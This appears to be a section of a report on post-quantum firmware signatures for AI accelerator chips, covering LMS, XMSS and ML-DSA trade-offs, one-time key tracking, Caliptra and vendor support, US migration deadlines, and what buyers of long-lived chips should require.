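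The advice is also less urgent than the word "immediately" suggests. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) says that much of the work would take months or years, and that some steps depend on others. For example, an organization must set up new certificate authorities before it can issue new certificates. The article recommends starting immediately but warns that trying to finish immediately would cause outages.

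### Post-quantum signatures for firmware

The NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, or CNSA 2.0, lists the algorithms the agency approves for national security systems. The NSA approves ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, for signing anything, including firmware. It approves LMS and XMSS only for signing software and firmware.

| Algorithm | Signature size | Public key size | Signatures per key |
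|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3,072-bit | 384 bytes | About 390 bytes | No fixed limit |
| Elliptic curve, P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | No fixed limit |
| LMS, as used in Caliptra | 1,620 bytes | 48 bytes | 32,768 |
| XMSS, SHA-256 with a tree of height 10 | 2,500 bytes | 64 bytes | 1,024 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 2,592 bytes | No fixed limit |

A large enough quantum computer could break the first two. LMS and XMSS depend only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades, but each signature uses up a one-time key.

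Signing a single digit from 0 to 15 shows how a one-time key works. The signer picks two secret numbers, x and y, hashes each of them 15 times and publishes the results. To sign the digit 9, the signer reveals x hashed 9 times and y hashed 6 times (15 − 9). The checker hashes the first value 6 more times and the second 9 more times, then checks that both match the published values.

A forger can hash a value again but can't reverse a hash. To change the 9 to a 10, the forger could hash the first value once more, but would also need y hashed only 5 times. If the signer then uses the same key to sign a 4, that signature reveals x hashed 4 times and y hashed 11 times. The forger can take x hashed 4 times from the second signature and y hashed 6 times from the first, then hash both further to sign 5, 6, 7 or 8.

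Real signatures use many such chains, and Caliptra's version of LMS uses 51. If the signer reuses a one-time key, a forger can keep changing an unimportant part of a malicious file until the file's hash falls within the range the two signatures have exposed.

LMS and XMSS arrange their one-time keys in a hash tree like the one in a public log, and the root of the tree serves as the public key. In Caliptra's version, a signature contains 51 chain values, one random value and the 15 hashes that link the one-time key to the root. At 24 bytes each, these come to 1,608 bytes, and labels add 12 more. The tree has 2^15 one-time keys. A company that signed 100 files a day would use them all in about 11 months, while one that signed ten a month would take about 270 years.

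The signer must therefore keep an exact record of which keys it has used. Encryption Consulting, a security firm, says these schemes require certified hardware modules and strict tracking. Restoring a module from last week's backup could also restore last week's counter, and the module would then reuse keys. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) notes that companies normally install such modules in pairs and back up their keys, and that the NSA had agreed to consider a safe way to export them. A signer can avoid the problem by giving each module its own tree and listing every tree's public key on the chip. Caliptra has room for this because it provides 32 slots for LMS keys.

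ML-DSA needs no counter, so backups are much simpler. Its weakness is that it relies on newer mathematics, the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic released a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, found that the attack needs far more computation than older ones against the actual standard. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest version of ML-DSA.

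The attack matters because the computation it requires grows more slowly than cryptographers expected as one measure of the lattice's size increases. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standard. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. According to the joint statement of 5 December, the weaknesses it describes are unrelated to this work.

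CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum standards, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. For firmware, the chip could require both a hash-based signature and an ML-DSA signature. An advance against lattices, which ML-DSA relies on, would then leave the hash-based signature intact. The chip must require both because if it accepted either one, it would be only as secure as the weaker scheme.

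### What current chips support

Caliptra's newer versions always require a quantum-resistant signature alongside the elliptic-curve one. In the first version, the manufacturer could use a fuse setting to leave off the check for LMS, the quantum-resistant signature, so a buyer can't assume that a chip with Caliptra uses quantum-resistant signatures.

NVIDIA and AMD both contribute to Caliptra, but that doesn't mean every product they sell uses it. The documented signature check on Hopper and Blackwell uses RSA. If the read-only code in those chips can't verify signatures made with another algorithm, no firmware update can make the first check quantum-resistant. AMD's EntrySign flaw also involved a check built on RSA. In 2024 AMD announced post-quantum support for its Spartan UltraScale+ family, but those are small programmable chips, not AI accelerators. A buyer needs to know whether the exact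 chip model and the other components with signed firmware in the server can verify post-quantum signatures.

### US deadlines

Otto reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Entrust quotes an NSA timetable under which firmware signing should use only CNSA 2.0 algorithms by 2030. According to slides by the NSA's Morgan Stern (2026), all equipment on these systems should be capable of quantum resistance by 2030, and the systems themselves should be quantum-resistant by 2031.

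Civilian agencies have later dates. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, calls for the most important civilian systems to use post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031, a year after its deadline for post-quantum key exchange. Switching key exchange first makes sense for most systems, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them later, but can't forge signatures until it can break the signature algorithm. Firmware is different because chips bought today may still be running in 2031 with the same signature check.

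The executive order also calls for a proposed rule, due by 19 December 2026, that would make certain federal contractors comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, sets 2035 as the target for remaining civilian systems and tells agencies to prioritize replacing equipment that can't support the new algorithms. These rules don't bind a private company that buys AI chips for its own use, but they may still help it, because a chipmaker that wants government customers has a reason to build the new checks into its products.

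### What to require of a long-lived chip

A buyer who expects to use a chip for five years or more should require boot code that checks a post-quantum signature from the first day, with the check permanently switched on. A promise to add the check in a later update isn't enough. The buyer can test the check by giving a sample chip a firmware image with a valid classical signature but no post-quantum one. The chip should refuse to run it.

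The chip should also have spare key slots for each algorithm, and the seller should demonstrate a complete key replacement on a sample before delivery. The buyer should ask how many times the seller can repeat the process, who can authorize it, and which governments can command those people. For a chip that enforces an international rule, the states bound by the rule need the same answers.

Attestations, licences and log checkpoints also need post-quantum signatures, since a forger could otherwise leave the firmware alone and falsify the chip's reports. These signatures are larger, and the NSA advises buyers to choose systems with enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. Vought recommends selecting algorithms through configuration files, so that administrators can change them without new software. That suits a server application better than a chip's first check, where anyone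 who controlled the file could select a broken algorithm. The boot code should contain a short, fixed list of algorithms and a fuse for retiring each one.

Independent validation would help a buyer trust these features, but it is still rare. R Street Institute cites a count of only 16 post-quantum implementations with the relevant US certification in September 2026. A buyer who can't find a certified product may have to accept one still under review. In that case, the buyer should get a written commitment that the seller will replace the chips if their signature check fails and no update can repair it.
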